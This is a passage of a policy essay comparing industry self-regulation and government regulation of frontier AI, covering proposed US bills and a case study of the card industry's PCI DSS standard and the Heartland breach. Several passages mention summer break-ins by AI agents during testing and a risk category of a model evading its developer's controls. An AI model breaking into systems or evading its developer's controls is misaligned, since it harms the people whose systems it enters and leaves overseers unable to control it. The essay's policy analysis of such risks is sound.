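Gadinis objects to the supervising agency itself, because the president can fire whoever runs it. Thomas's private board addresses only part of this objection, since the agency would still approve the organization's rules and budget, veto governors, and write a rule where the organization failed to. The public would need those powers if the industry captured the board, but a president could also use them against a company he disliked.

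Gadinis would therefore leave officials much less to do. A full-time board with no ties to the companies would write a safety standard, and auditors would check that each developer met it. His model is international accounting, where a monitoring board of securities regulators has had a veto over appointments since 2009 but no other power. He argues that structure alone is weak protection and that outsiders have to inspect what a company does. His example is OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to check the chief executive but failed when it came into conflict with him. He notes that California registered inspectors in September, but they have no common standard to inspect against.

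Companies follow accounting standards because securities law makes listed firms file audited accounts, and regulators decide which standards count. Gadinis's AI standard would lack this legal backing. No federal law requires an AI developer to meet an outside safety standard, so his design needs either a statute or customers powerful enough to insist on compliance. A statute would bring back an official whom the president can fire, but that official would have less room for favoritism if unable to rewrite the standard.

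Other designs also rely on private auditors but give the government a larger role. Writers in Lawfare have suggested that audits could be compulsory, or that companies could volunteer for them in exchange for limits on their liability. Under the plan in Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Congress or a rulemaking agency would set the standards, and accredited private testers would apply them and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

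### Capture, small firms and the need for a statute

Aidan Gomez accused the big American labs of forming a cartel, and that accusation applies to a supervised body too, since incumbents would help write its rules. In April, Thomas answered this kind of objection by arguing that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so compliance adds little to the total. Potential competitors and their investors could object to an unfair rule during public comment, before it took effect. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities.

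Thomas's cost argument is stronger for companies that spend billions on training than for those that don't. In July the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American systems. If an American startup did the same, the fixed cost of examinations would burden it much more than Google. Businesses that deploy open-weight models would be even worse off. Under Thomas's plan, they would follow the supervising agency's rules but have no part in the self-regulatory organization, whereas Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board.

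Capture is the more serious objection. Critics have long accused FINRA of leniency toward the brokerages that fund it, and Kahn thinks an AI body could be just as lenient. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap." Thomas argues that members would want their rivals scrutinized, because any given rule costs some companies more than others. Even if that is true of a single rule, a dozen companies that all expect to be examined could come to prefer lenient examiners. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, but argues that the public and the agency can watch a dozen firms far more closely than FINRA's 3,000.

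His stronger reply is that the agency could act when the organization does not, by writing the missing rule, enforcing directly against a member, or penalizing the organization for neglecting its duty. That requires a capable agency. Thomas and OpenAI would both build it around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. Companies would have little reason to fear a rule from an agency with such unstable leadership.

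An independent majority on the board is the only protection against capture that companies could adopt on their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write it into the bylaws of their planned Standards Authority, but they could remove it just as easily. Congress would have to enact the other protections, which are compulsory membership, binding sanctions, the levy on computing, and the agency's power to overrule the organization. The main reply on entry barriers, that the agency rather than the incumbents would control the threshold, also depends on legislation. Of the replies on entry barriers, only the exemption for small developers would work without a law, because a voluntary body doesn't bind companies that don't join.

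Thomas suggests a first step that would not have to wait for legislation. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can shield such agreements from antitrust suits. The resulting group would write testing guidelines, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would approve them, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that complied. This would give the companies most of the antitrust protection they want and the government a veto over the guidelines. But it would put little pressure on a developer with no federal contracts, and a later president could easily end the purchasing rule.

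Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, but says it has never done so. That is too strong, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. Its salaries are still far below $1 million, and high pay would be the hardest of these advantages for Congress to grant.

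## The case for rules set by government

Supporters of government-set rules accept Thomas's argument that competition penalizes caution, but they disagree with him about who should write the rule that binds all the companies. A common rule can still be too weak, because people outside the companies would bear most of the losses from an accident.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost the industry $500 million and save the public $2 billion in expected losses, but companies would bear only $100 million of those losses through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing would be worth four times its cost, yet requiring it would leave the industry $400 million worse off, so even a company that isn't reckless could vote against it. Independent governors might outvote the companies, but critics of self-regulation would rather leave the decision to officials who answer to the people at risk.

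Deciding how much risk people should bear takes more than technical skill. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verifiers for AI, calls most of the regulatory decisions "deeply value-laden choices." Fathom also doubts that private insurance can govern AI risk, because insurers cannot price that risk until the government settles who is liable for what.

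A government also has powers that a private body lacks unless a legislature grants them. It can demand to see an unreleased model, while outside testers today see only what the company chooses to show. It can order a company to withdraw a model, while a voluntary body can at most expel the company, which can keep selling. It can bind companies that never joined a voluntary agreement. Microsoft did not sign the September accord, and the six signatories cannot force it to. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, favors independent monitors inside AI companies, but he argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require every company to have them.

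Congress could give such powers to an industry body, as it did with FINRA, but it would face legal obstacles. The Cato Institute, which is generally skeptical of large agencies, warns that "Congress cannot copy and paste FINRA into the AI context." Writing rules, investigating labs and deciding disputes each raise different constitutional concerns when a private body does them. A government agency avoids most of these concerns but faces others. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud, and AI companies would probably cite that ruling to challenge large fines.

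### The coalition letter and the Roosevelt Institute

Twenty organizations and five individuals made this case on September 16, 2026, in a letter to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories, who seldom work together, include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law in the state assembly, signed as an individual.

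Their main demand is that government, "not AI companies," set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also want mandatory, independent audits of models and the development process, with more examination before companies deploy a model internally or to the public. They want federal law to be a floor, so that states can go further. They call these terms the minimum for any federal framework and leave whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots for Congress to take up as well.

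The signatories' best evidence is that nobody outside the companies can see whether they keep their own safety commitments. That supports compulsory audits more directly than it supports government-written standards, since an auditor could check a company against its own framework, as Google proposes. The signatories base their case for the standards themselves on the industry's record, writing that companies have broken public trust "time and again" with products that endanger users, but they name no product. The summer's break-ins by AI agents are stronger support, because they happened at companies that already had safety frameworks.

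Thomas's design would probably fail the coalition's first test, since the industry body would write the first draft of most rules.

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published two articles on the subject that month. In *Fear Itself*, the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), objects that AI companies are raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

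Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, takes a less absolute position in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026). He allows self-regulatory organizations a narrow role in AI regulation, but not as a substitute for public oversight. Steele first asks who decides when and how companies deploy AI models. He wants regulation that keeps up with the technology without locking in a system that serves a few incumbents and their investors. Aidan Gomez also objects to locking in such a system.

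In a narrow role of this kind, an industry body could, for example, maintain testing software and train examiners while a public agency decided which tests a model must pass and whether it could go on sale. Thomas and Steele would both keep an agency in charge, but they disagree about how much it should leave to the industry before stepping in. Steele's caution comes from finance, where self-regulation has the longest record.

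### Amodei's agency and Anthropic's draft bill

Some of the demand for a government regulator comes from the companies. In 2026, according to a Lawfare podcast, the heads of three leading labs proposed different models. Hassabis chose FINRA, Altman looked to the international governance of nuclear technology, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a release. Airlines cannot fly a new type of airliner until its manufacturer has proved that the design meets the FAA's standards and the agency has certified it.

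Aviation is an impressive precedent because flying on American airlines has become extremely safe. It also shows how a strong agency can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and it did this for Boeing's 737 Max. Two of those planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the rules for delegating certification in 2020. An AI agency short of engineers would also be tempted to delegate its work to AI companies.

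Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less power than the aviation comparison suggests. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that it set out proposals the company had been advocating since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

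California's Senate Bill 53 uses similar numbers to define the risks a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft would instead have used its numbers to decide when the government may act, and would also have required the danger to be imminent. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not meet that test unless officials could show that something far worse was about to follow.

Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would have examined the labs and their models periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it. The labs could have paid the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would have kept a lab from paying for a favorable result, but the lab could still have hired a more agreeable evaluator the next time.

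Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. When the government stopped Fable 5 in June, it did not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic can fairly answer that this was the problem with the June decision, since it had asked for a process based on technical facts. But a process can require evidence without requiring officials to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. Within days the company said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

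### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three proposals in Congress go further. They differ in how much the Commerce Department's new regulator would decide for itself.

The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other representatives introduced on July 23 (Obernolte's office, 2026). It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Trahan's office (2026), that draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents to federal and state regulators. Each would also have to hire at least one independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the July bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte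 has not formally joined the new version.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline for AI safety legislation on November 19. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

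| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standard | The federal regulator, through its approval decisions | The government |
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, because every release of an advanced model needs approval | The Commerce Secretary, with emergency powers almost at once |
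| Penalties | Civil penalties and court injunctions in the June draft | An unapproved model stays off the market | Civil penalties, plus liability when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties |

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) is a precedent for the private verifiers in FRONTIER and MONITOR. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. They thought legislatures lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules and that self-regulation left companies unaccountable to the public. The weakness of this approach is that verifiers compete for the business of the companies they judge. Licensing verifiers helps only if the government is willing to revoke the licenses of those that are too lenient.

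MONITOR differs from the other two mainly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. A licensing law keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, so delay hurts the developer. If the law only lets officials block a release, the model goes out unless they act in time, and the public bears the risk of delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier policy blueprint, observed that a gate works only to the extent that the Center has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed Center would delay releases under MONITOR and could let models out unchecked under FRONTIER.

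SAFE comes closest to what the coalition asked for. Hashim and colleagues explain that its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before public release. The summer's break-ins happened during testing, which a check at public release would not cover. SAFE's liability rule addresses the gap shown in the invented example above by making developers pay for more of the harm their models do to strangers. But a company can pay only what it owns, so liability would deter a costly break-in better than a catastrophe.

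SAFE would also let the Center limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into building them. The Center could require a set level of human oversight too, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Antitrust law would make the same limits risky for a voluntary body.

### Speed, expertise and political control

Advocates of industry bodies reply that government is too slow. The Washington Examiner (2026) argued in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* that frontier AI "moves on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking." The bills' progress offers some support for this. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* praised, but its sponsor was still revising it more than four months later. Bills also die when this Congress ends in early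 January, so the sponsors will have to start again. Most of SAFE's measures would then wait another 18 months, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day.

The government can stop a model faster than it can write standards, as the June export-control order took effect within hours. The bills rely on this difference. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, and its sponsors say they built it to adapt as the technology changes. FRONTIER avoids fixed federal standards, which is why Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised it. Writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work," he said in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. FRONTIER answers the objection about speed by giving up what the coalition most wanted.

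Expertise is a harder problem. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the labs' precautions, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). But there are only about five frontier labs, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

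SAFE's embedded evaluators would fit that scale. At Thomas's figure of $1 million for a good engineer, ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $50 million a year, which is tiny by federal standards. The obstacle is that ordinary federal pay stops at about $200,000. FRONTIER and MONITOR avoid this limit by using private verifiers, who can pay market salaries, but the developer then hires its own tester.

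The bills are weakest on political control. Gadinis objects to any regulator the president can fire, and all three proposals give power to the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. MONITOR is the most vulnerable to it, because an official could punish a disfavored company just by leaving its application unanswered. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, and a court could overturn an unjustified refusal, but a developer might lose months of sales while it waited.

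Supporters can reply that the president already has this leverage through export controls, and that a statute with written criteria would be an improvement. That is true only if the statute also limits the export-control power. Otherwise a company could satisfy the new regulator and still receive a letter like the one Anthropic got.

The federal floor helps when a regulator is too friendly to companies. If the Commerce Department stopped enforcing its rules, California and New York could keep enforcing theirs. But the states could not protect a company from a hostile president, because no state can overrule a federal order to withdraw a model.

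## Did the card networks' security standard protect card data?

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) probably made card data harder to steal, but nobody seems to have published a fair estimate of how much theft it prevented. The best-documented fall in card fraud came from a different measure, the switch to chip cards. The card networks have imposed PCI DSS since 2004, and no government agency approves its rules or reviews the penalties, so it is a good test of self-regulation without a supervisor. Nobody has yet run an industry standards body for frontier AI, so the argument over one depends on how such bodies have worked in other industries.

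### Who wrote the rules, and for whom

In the early 2000s each card network had its own security program, so a shop that accepted several brands of card had to satisfy several sets of rules. Merchants complained about this, according to the 2009 congressional testimony of Russo, general manager of the PCI Security Standards Council (*Do the Payment Card Industry Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*). The networks agreed on a common standard in December 2004. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the Council to maintain it.

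Merchants, banks and processors can join the Council as "participating organizations," and more than 500 had joined by 2009. They comment on drafts, and most of the 21 seats on the board of advisors are elected, but the five networks kept final authority. At a congressional hearing where Russo also testified, Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, complained that the networks and their banks held all the power over the mandates and the fines (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010).

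The card networks wrote rules mainly for other companies, which creates a different problem from the usual worry that self-regulating companies will go easy on themselves. A network pays nothing when a shop has to buy a firewall, so it has little reason to ask for less, but it has a strong reason to do so when the remedy would cost the networks and their banks money.

Jones gave two examples. The standard required encryption of card numbers except on private networks, including the lines between a retailer and its bank. Michaels had asked for three years to send its bank encrypted numbers, but the bank would not accept them. The other was the networks' own process for disputed charges. When a customer questioned a payment, the bank asked the shop for the receipt, and the shop had to find it by card number, so retailers stored numbers they would rather have deleted. Jones wanted the networks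 to issue a unique code for each payment so that a shop could look up the sale without keeping the card number.

### From twelve requirements to a fine

The standard has twelve groups of requirements. Firms must install firewalls, change factory settings, protect stored card data, encrypt data sent over public networks, block malicious software and fix flaws in their own programs. The requirements also cover who may see card data, how users log in, physical access to machines, activity logs, regular security tests and written policies. Version 3.2.1, which took effect in 2019 and expired in March 2024, divided these into 252 detailed requirements. The central one bars shops from keeping the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after the bank has approved the payment, because a thief could copy them onto a blank card.

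How closely anyone checks depends on how many card payments a merchant handles. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, give the levels that roughly match most networks' programs:

| Level | Card payments a year | Scan of the merchant's systems from outside | Visit from an approved assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Every quarter | Required |
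| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Every quarter | Required by some networks |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Every quarter | Not required |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 | Every quarter | Not required |

Merchants that don't need a visit from an assessor fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Most merchants are small enough to do this, so nobody from outside ever looks at how they store card data, which a remote scan cannot check. The Council trains and approves the assessors and scanning companies, but merchants choose and pay the ones they use.

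The Council has no power to punish anyone. The card networks impose penalties through their contracts with each merchant's bank, known as the acquiring bank. The network fines the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant under a separate contract. The networks publish no schedule of fines, but Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry sources that put the fines between $5,000 and $100,000 a month.

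Even the highest of these fines adds up to only $1.2 million a year. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) cites a forecast that the average top-level merchant would spend almost $3 million on compliance in 2008. A large retailer that considered only the monthly fines could have saved money by breaking the rules. Park and Hastings point out that the acquiring bank is also a poor enforcer, because a merchant that resents a fine can switch banks.

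The costs that follow a breach are much larger, and who bears them depends on how the thief uses the stolen number. Cardholders normally lose nothing, because the networks promise them zero liability. If the thief put the number on a counterfeit card and used it in a shop, the bank that issued the original card traditionally took the loss and also paid to replace the card. If the thief used the number online, the merchant usually had to refund the money. The networks lose little from any one fraud because their income comes from fees, but they would lose a great deal if people stopped trusting cards.

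At the 2009 hearing, Visa said issuing banks bore most of the losses, while Jones said retailers did. Both were partly right, because the networks' recovery programs let issuing banks reclaim some of their losses from the side that suffered the breach. The National Retail Federation therefore saw the whole standard as a way to move risk off the banks' balance sheets, and retailers later took that complaint to antitrust enforcers.

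A network's strongest threat is to stop handling a merchant's payments. According to the federation, Visa and MasterCard had more than 80 percent of the market for general-purpose cards, and Jones said a retailer like Michaels could not survive without Visa. A merchant could not avoid the standard by choosing another network, because all five had adopted it. But cutting off a national chain would also have cost Visa a lot of fees, so the threat was more credible against small merchants. For the largest merchants, Visa combined potential fines with $20 million in incentive payments, and by 2009 about 90 percent of large American merchants had passed an assessment.

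### What happened at Heartland

Processors, which carry payment data between shops and the networks, also faced a public sanction. Visa published a list of processors that had passed an assessment, and merchants could consult it before choosing one. The list included Heartland Payment Systems, a New Jersey company that handled 4.2 billion transactions a year for more than 250,000 clients.

The attack on Heartland began in late 2007 with a web form whose code was several years old. The form was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and the computer carries them out. The thieves used it to get into Heartland's corporate network. According to Cheney, they spent almost six months hiding from antivirus software while they looked for a way into the separate network that processed payments. Once inside, they installed a "sniffer,"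 a program that copies data as it passes, and collected card numbers, expiration dates and some cardholders' names.

Heartland disclosed the breach on January 20, 2009. The thieves had taken about 130 million card numbers, the largest theft of card data on record at the time, according to Daly in *Congress Sees a Need To ‘Do Something’ About Data Security*. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said approved assessors had certified the company several times while the flaw was there, and that its certification was valid during the breach. The standard already required firms to guard against common programming errors, but the assessors missed Heartland's violation year after year.

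After the breach became public, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors, along with RBS WorldPay, another processor that thieves had broken into. Visa did not penalize merchants that continued to use either company, and Heartland was back on the list by May, after a new assessment. A public list can warn customers only if companies are removed before a breach, which did not happen with Heartland.

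By August 2009 Heartland had spent or set aside more than $32 million for lawyers, investigators, possible fines and settlements, and the breach had initially halved its stock market value. It then agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa, $41.4 million with MasterCard, $5 million with Discover and $3.6 million with American Express. Much of that money was meant for the banks that had issued the stolen cards. The four settlements came to about $110 million, or roughly 85 cents per stolen card. A supervisor with a slow court process might not have collected such a substantial penalty so quickly. But the penalty came only after thieves revealed the flaw, which had cost Heartland nothing in the years when nobody exploited it.

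Carr responded by having Heartland and its suppliers build payment terminals, priced at $300 to $500, that encrypted a card's data at the moment of the swipe, so that a sniffer further along would collect only unreadable data. He also noticed that criminals had used the method from a 2008 break-in at the Hannaford supermarket chain many times before they reached Heartland, so he helped set up a group in which competing processors could warn one another about methods of attack. The companies that joined handled about 85 percent of the industry's processed transactions.

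The Council developed a standard for Heartland's remedy, encrypting card data from the terminal onward, but the networks did not require merchants to use it. Merchants did get an incentive, because a shop that encrypts at the terminal has fewer systems for an assessor to inspect. According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), the requirement to encrypt card data in transit still applies only to "open, public networks," the same limit that Jones criticized 15 years earlier. Judged by whether its rules tightened after a failure, the standard did poorly on the weakness that let thieves read Heartland's data.

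### How many firms comply, and who checks

Verizon, the telecommunications company, also assesses compliance with PCI DSS and has published the longest series of figures on it. Assessors visit a firm some months before its annual assessment is due, and Verizon counts the firm as fully compliant only if every applicable control is in place. Nearly all of these firms had passed an earlier assessment, so the figure shows how many stay compliant between assessments.

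The share of firms that fully comply with the card networks' standard, PCI DSS, has never been much more than half. It was 11.1 percent in 2013, up 3.6 points in a year, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). It rose to 48.4 percent in 2015 and a peak of 55.4 percent in 2016, then fell to 27.9 percent in 2019. In *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*, Verizon blamed the decline on business leaders' lack of long-term strategy. The share recovered to 43.4 percent in 2020, then fell each year to 14.3 percent in 2023.

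The latest drop looks worse than it was, for two reasons. The samples are small, as the published percentages imply that about 11 of 34 firms were fully compliant in 2022 and about 9 of 63 in 2023. A firm also fails if it lacks a single control, and firms in the 2023 sample lacked an average of 4.5 percent of the controls they needed, down from 7.7 percent in 2019. Verizon suggests that many firms were busy preparing for a new version of the standard. It also warns that the firms are not a representative sample, and it sells assessments, so it gains when executives worry about compliance.

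In most years, firms did worst on the eleventh group of requirements, which covers regular security testing, and in 2023 fewer than half met all the requirements in that group. Such testing is how companies find flaws like the one that remained in Heartland's web form for years.

The checks on small online shops have a worse record. Rahaman and colleagues built a fake shopping site with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off, and paid six scanning services between $250 and $2,995 a year to certify it. All six certified the site while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. None of the Council-approved scanners detected SQL injection, more than ten years after thieves used it on Heartland. The researchers also ran a light scan on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them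 from certification.

The tests did not cover visits by assessors, which outsiders cannot study without the assessors' cooperation. The evidence about those visits comes from individual failures. Hannaford received its certificate on February 28, 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Target was also certified when thieves took 40 million card numbers from it in 2013.

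The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to find out whether such cases were typical. In March 2016 it ordered nine assessment companies, including Verizon, Mandiant and PricewaterhouseCoopers, to file special reports on how they worked (FTC, 2016). It asked each company how many assessments it did a year, what share of clients it found compliant and how much revenue the work brought in, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2016), noted that the FTC asked about conflicts of interest and whether clients had a say in the scope of an assessment or the drafting of the report. The FTC also requested the contracts, notes and test results from sample assessments.

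These were the right questions, because a bank learns nothing from a certificate if the assessor passes every client. The simplest way to check for this is to look at the share of clients that fail. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings, and the networks have never published the failure rate. The PCI Security Standards Council said in 2018 that it had no part in enforcement and no access to Verizon's survey results. After more than 20 years, the public still does not know how often assessors fail a client.

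### Did the standard reduce theft?

Even perfect compliance figures would not show how much theft the standard prevented, and a fair comparison is hard to find because almost every firm that accepts cards is subject to it. Economists do not seem to have published an estimate of the theft prevented by PCI DSS or by the state laws that borrowed from it, such as the Minnesota statute described in *Minnesota's PCI Law* (Graves, 2008).

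*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) examined a related policy, state laws that make companies tell people when a breach exposes their data. States passed these laws at different times, so the study could compare firms in states that already had one with firms in states that did not yet. It found no effect on breaches, and its estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. The study is not direct evidence about card security, but it does show that a sensible-sounding security rule can fail to change the number of breaches, and that researchers can detect the failure when the data are public.

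Park and Hastings compare PCI DSS with three sets of government rules: American health privacy law and Europe's data protection and cybersecurity laws. They report "success rates" of 32 percent for PCI DSS and 70 to 92 percent for the others, and conclude that stronger penalties go with better compliance. The figures are not comparable. The 32 percent is Verizon's figure for the share of firms in full compliance. For the health and data protection laws, they divide the number of penalties by the number of organizations, multiply by 10,000 and subtract the result from one, so a regulator that never punished anybody would score 100 percent. The 70 percent for European cybersecurity is a projection of how many member states would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025. Their point about the acquiring bank's conflict of interest is sound without these numbers.

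The card networks have the data for a better comparison. Merchants with slightly more than 6 million payments a year must pay for an assessor's visit, while some with slightly fewer do not have to. If these visits prevent theft, merchants just above that threshold should suffer fewer breaches than those just below it.

Until someone publishes that, we have only a rough trend and informed opinion. Daly reported that Visa's chief risk officer said in 2014 that fraud was near a historic low, at about six cents per $100 charged. But banks had learned to spot suspicious payments as they happened, which lowers fraud even when thieves steal just as many card numbers. Jones, who had criticized the standard at length, still thought card data was safer than before the standard existed, though he thought it would probably have become safer anyway.

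### "No compliant firm has suffered a breach"

Visa told Congress in 2009 that, to its knowledge, no organization that had fully implemented the standard and kept to it had suffered a breach. Russo said the Council's members had never found such a case either. Verizon made the same claim about every card breach it had investigated, according to Information Security Buzz (2017).

Anyone defending the standard has to explain why Heartland, Hannaford and Target all had certificates. Russo's explanation was that an assessment is a snapshot. A firm can be compliant on the day the assessor signs the report and not the next week, because someone delays a software update or ignores a log. Verizon's figures show that this happens often. The snapshot explanation cannot account for Heartland, where the flaw was present at several assessments in a row, so the certificate was wrong on the day it was signed.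 Hannaford is almost as hard to explain, since the thieves were already inside when its certificate arrived. The networks could blame the assessors for these cases, but the assessors are part of the networks' own system.

The share of all firms that comply also affects how strongly a run of noncompliant breached firms supports the standard. In Verizon's 2013 sample, 11.1 percent of firms were fully compliant. At that rate, if the standard made no difference to a firm's risk, ten breached firms would all be noncompliant about 31 percent of the time. At the 2016 rate of 55.4 percent, this would happen about three times in 10,000. The pattern would therefore have been strong evidence for the standard in years of high compliance, provided that someone had inspected the breached firms and the others in the same way.

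An assessor on a routine visit checks samples of a company's systems without knowing whether there is anything to find, whereas an investigator after a breach knows that thieves got in and traces how. The standard is so broad that the thieves' route will almost always involve something it covers, such as passwords, updates, logs or testing. A similar search of a firm that had not been breached might have found just as many failures.

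A finding of noncompliance also helps the networks recover losses from the breached firm's bank, which recovers them from the firm. In 2013 the shoe retailer Genesco sued Visa over more than $13 million that Visa had collected from Genesco's banks after a breach, arguing that no violation on its part justified the charge. The networks set the rules, approved the investigators and collected the money if the investigators found a violation, though this does not show that the investigators were dishonest.

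Assessors could test the defence by examining a mix of breached and unbreached firms, using records frozen on the same date and without knowing which firms had been breached. If the breached firms were no less compliant than the rest, the defence would fail. Even one breached firm that these assessors found to have every control in place would refute the claim as Visa stated it. The networks could also publish the breach rates of certified and uncertified merchants of the same size. If certified merchants were breached much less often, the networks would have far stronger evidence than the claim they made to Congress.

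### Chip cards and the rule about who pays

PCI DSS is meant to keep thieves from getting card data, while chip cards make stolen data less useful. A magnetic stripe gives the same information every time, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a thief who records one payment cannot use it to make a working copy of the chip.

Britain switched to chip cards about a decade before the United States. Losses on in-person card payments fell by two-thirds, from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007, according to figures cited by the House committee's chairwoman. Card fraud inside Britain fell 32 percent between 2006 and 2007, but counterfeit fraud against British cardholders rose 46 percent, because thieves used copies of the cards' magnetic stripes in countries without chip terminals.

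The United States was one of those countries. Cheney cites an estimate that converting it to chip cards would cost more than $10 billion. Issuing banks would have to replace their cards and merchants their terminals, and for years nobody wanted to pay. The networks got them to convert with a liability rule, which Visa announced in 2011 and applied to most merchants from October 2015. If a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips, the merchant's bank had to pay, and it passed the cost on to the merchant. If the terminal could read chips but the issuing bank had never put one on the card, the issuing bank paid.

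Visa reported that by December 2018 counterfeit losses at American merchants with chip terminals were 76 percent lower than in September 2015. The fall across all merchants was smaller, because criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes at merchants that had not upgraded. The Federal Reserve estimates that fraud on in-person card payments across all merchants fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016.

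Over the same year, fraud on remote payments, most of them online, rose from about $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total card fraud went up. Online shopping was growing by about 15 percent a year, which accounts for only part of the roughly one-third rise in remote fraud. The rest looks like thieves changing their methods, as they had in other countries that adopted chips. Leach (2014), then the Council's chief technology officer, had told the Senate in *Safeguarding Consumers' Financial Data* that chips would cut counterfeiting in shops but would not stop malicious software from stealing card numbers. Leach expected fraud to move to less secure channels and said PCI DSS would remain necessary.

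The liability rule, also written by the industry, worked better than the monthly fines because nobody had to judge whether a shop had good security. The bank only had to know whether the terminal could read a chip, and the loss fell on whichever side had failed to upgrade. PCI DSS assessors, by contrast, have to judge hundreds of controls, and they are paid by the companies they assess.

But the networks were slow to use this tool. The chip standard was about 20 years old by 2014, and the United States was the last major industrial country to adopt it. The networks also gave way under pressure, twice extending the deadline for gas stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, from October 2017 to October 2020 and then to April 2021.

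### Version 4 and the deadlines of 2025

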